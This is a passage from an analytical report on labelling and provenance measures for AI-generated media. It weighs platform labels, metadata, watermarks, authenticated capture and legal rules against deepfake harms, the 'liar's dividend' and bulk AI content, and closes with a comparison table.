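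Marks could still help in smaller ways. A victim could use a watermark to convince an employer or the police that a picture is fake. A mark that identifies the user could help investigators find the person who made the picture. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a signed user identifier in every AI image. A classifier examines each picture together with its caption, and the system decodes the identifier only if the classifier flags the post as harmful.

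Guan and colleagues prefer hidden identifiers to having AI services keep logs, which they say raises privacy concerns and fails when people run open-source tools themselves. But hidden identifiers would fail there too, since those people can leave them out. Abusers can also share pictures in private groups where no platform classifier scans them.

Refusing to generate intimate images of people without their consent, and removing such images quickly, would do more to reduce the harm they cause than any of the five outcomes. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim doesn't have to prove which tool made the picture, so the law works equally well on marked and unmarked files.

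### Doubt about genuine recordings

As people learn how much AI can fake, someone caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim that it is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported in September that experts feared voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fake ads. Nobody seems to have counted how often politicians or companies falsely dismiss real recordings as fake, so the best figures come from laboratory studies.

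Clark and Lewandowsky tested the liar's claim directly by falsely flagging real videos as deepfakes. When they flagged the official's confession, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9%, and average ratings of her guilt did not change significantly. The liar gains something, but in both cases most viewers still believed the recording.

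Even a general warning about deepfakes lowered viewers' ratings of the official's guilt, although it did not make them more likely to think his video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. They also advise labelling a video only when it is certainly a deepfake, because a wrong label looks like independent support for the liar.

Authenticated capture would help most with this harm. A news agency with a signed photo of a minister taking an envelope could rebut the claim that AI made it, though the minister could still say that somebody staged the scene. Authenticated capture would help less with recordings like the confession in the experiment, which looks like footage secretly filmed in a bar. People who film such scenes use whatever phone they have and may be afraid to sign the footage. Apple's Reference Images don't cover video.

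Open metadata would help with published news footage, provided that viewers don't mistake a valid signature for proof that the event happened. A single watermark standard would do less. Someone who falsely calls a genuine recording fake can explain the missing watermark by saying that the accuser used a generator that doesn't add one. The liar could also use an AI editing tool to put a genuine watermark on a copy of the recording.

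### AI content in bulk

An audit by Stanusch and colleagues, summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that roughly a quarter of the posts in top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-made content in June 2025. Much of this material does not deceive anyone about anything important. It does harm by taking attention and income from people who make things themselves, and by making feeds tedious.

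Marks work better against this problem than against the other harms. Most of the content appears in public feeds, and its makers use popular tools and seldom have a strong reason to remove a watermark. Missing a few files does little damage, since a viewer who sees one AI cat video instead of ten is still better off. Platform labels could reach most of the content, but they would help more if platforms also let viewers filter out labelled posts or showed those posts less often, because a label alone reduces likes only slightly.

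A shared watermark would make it easier for small platforms that can't afford good classifiers to detect AI-generated media. It would also let them measure how much of it they carry, as Susser and colleagues propose for music services and for sites where scientists post research papers before peer review. Authenticated capture would do almost nothing until most cameras signed their pictures, and it would do nothing for music or text.

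Labels would also harm honest users of AI. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely on its own. A charity that labeled an AI-drawn diagram about vaccines might lose trust in the same way as a content farm.

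### What success would cost

Each outcome would also create problems of its own, and some of these would grow as the standard spread.

Detailed records may expose witnesses as well as forgers. C2PA lets people delete a location from a record. But in its own study of possible harms, quoted by World Privacy Forum, C2PA warns that deleted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that states might abuse the system. This risk is largest if open metadata becomes universal and apps attach names by default. Apple's anonymous signatures show that authenticated capture can avoid much of it.

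Guan and colleagues' proposal carries the greatest danger. Whoever holds the decryption key and decides what counts as harmful could use the same system against a blackmailer or a dissident. Their classifier scores 0.99 on a standard test, meaning it ranks a random harmful post above a random harmless one 99% of the time. That score doesn't determine how many harmless posts it would flag in use. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ten million harmless posts, the system would decode the identity of whoever was behind each of those 100,000 posts.

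A universal standard could also count against people who can't use it. Susser and colleagues argue that a checker can deter people from deleting metadata only if it treats missing metadata as suspicious, so everyone would have to attach a record to genuine and AI-made files alike. Suppose cameras sign 80% of genuine photos taken in London and 5% of those from a war zone where people have old phones. If editors distrusted unsigned photos, they would doubt 20% of the genuine photos from London and 95% of those from the war zone, where witnesses most need to be believed.

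Wrong labels harm artists and photographers. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* warns that inaccurate labels may cast doubt on creators' genuine work, and Altay and Gilardi's experiment supports this for headlines. Viewers may not press platforms to fix the problem. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 33.6% thought missing labels on AI images were the worse mistake, 17.4% thought wrong labels on human-made images were worse, and nearly half thought the two equally bad.

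People may not trust labels even when they are accurate. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. But in the group where every label was correct, 67.3% thought they had noticed an unlabelled AI image. People in the study's focus groups also suspected that platforms would apply labels selectively.

The one-watermark outcome would give a single firm great influence over what people accept as real. If Google's detector wrongly flagged a photo of a massacre as AI-generated, every newsroom and platform that relied on it would get the same wrong answer. A government that wanted to discredit the photo would need to pressure only one company. Platform labels would spread this risk, since Instagram could mislabel a photo that TikTok labels correctly. A legal minimum requiring both a watermark and open metadata would at least give newsrooms a second source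 of evidence.

### The outcomes compared

In the table, E marks a judgement based at least partly on measurements, such as label experiments and platform audits, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. Both E's are in the row for platform labels because researchers have been able to test existing labels, while the other outcomes have not yet happened at scale.

| Outcome | Political and crisis deception | Impersonation fraud | Sexual deepfakes | Doubt about genuine recordings | AI content in bulk |
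|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform labels | Some help in public feeds; many fakes have no label, and warnings only partly work (E) | Helps with ads, not calls (R) | Little, since viewers often know the image is fake (R) | Wrong labels can make it worse (E) | Considerable help, especially with filters (R) |
| Open metadata | Can reveal old footage, but only if the record survives (R) | Almost none (R) | Almost none (R) | Some help for published news (R) | Some help with commercial tools (R) |
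| One watermark | Catches reposted AI clips; misses unmarked tools and old footage (R) | Little, unless phones check calls (R) | May help trace users of commercial tools (R) | Little, since a clean result proves little (R) | Considerable help, including for measurement (R) |
| Authenticated capture | Helps newsrooms prove that their own pictures are genuine (R) | Almost none (R) | None (R) | Most help, mainly for planned photography (R) | Almost none (R) |
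| Legal minimum | Reaches campaigns and commercial tools, not covert forgers (R) | Little (R) | Little; removal laws do more (R) | Little, unless cameras must sign too (R) | Considerable help if platforms must read the marks (R) |
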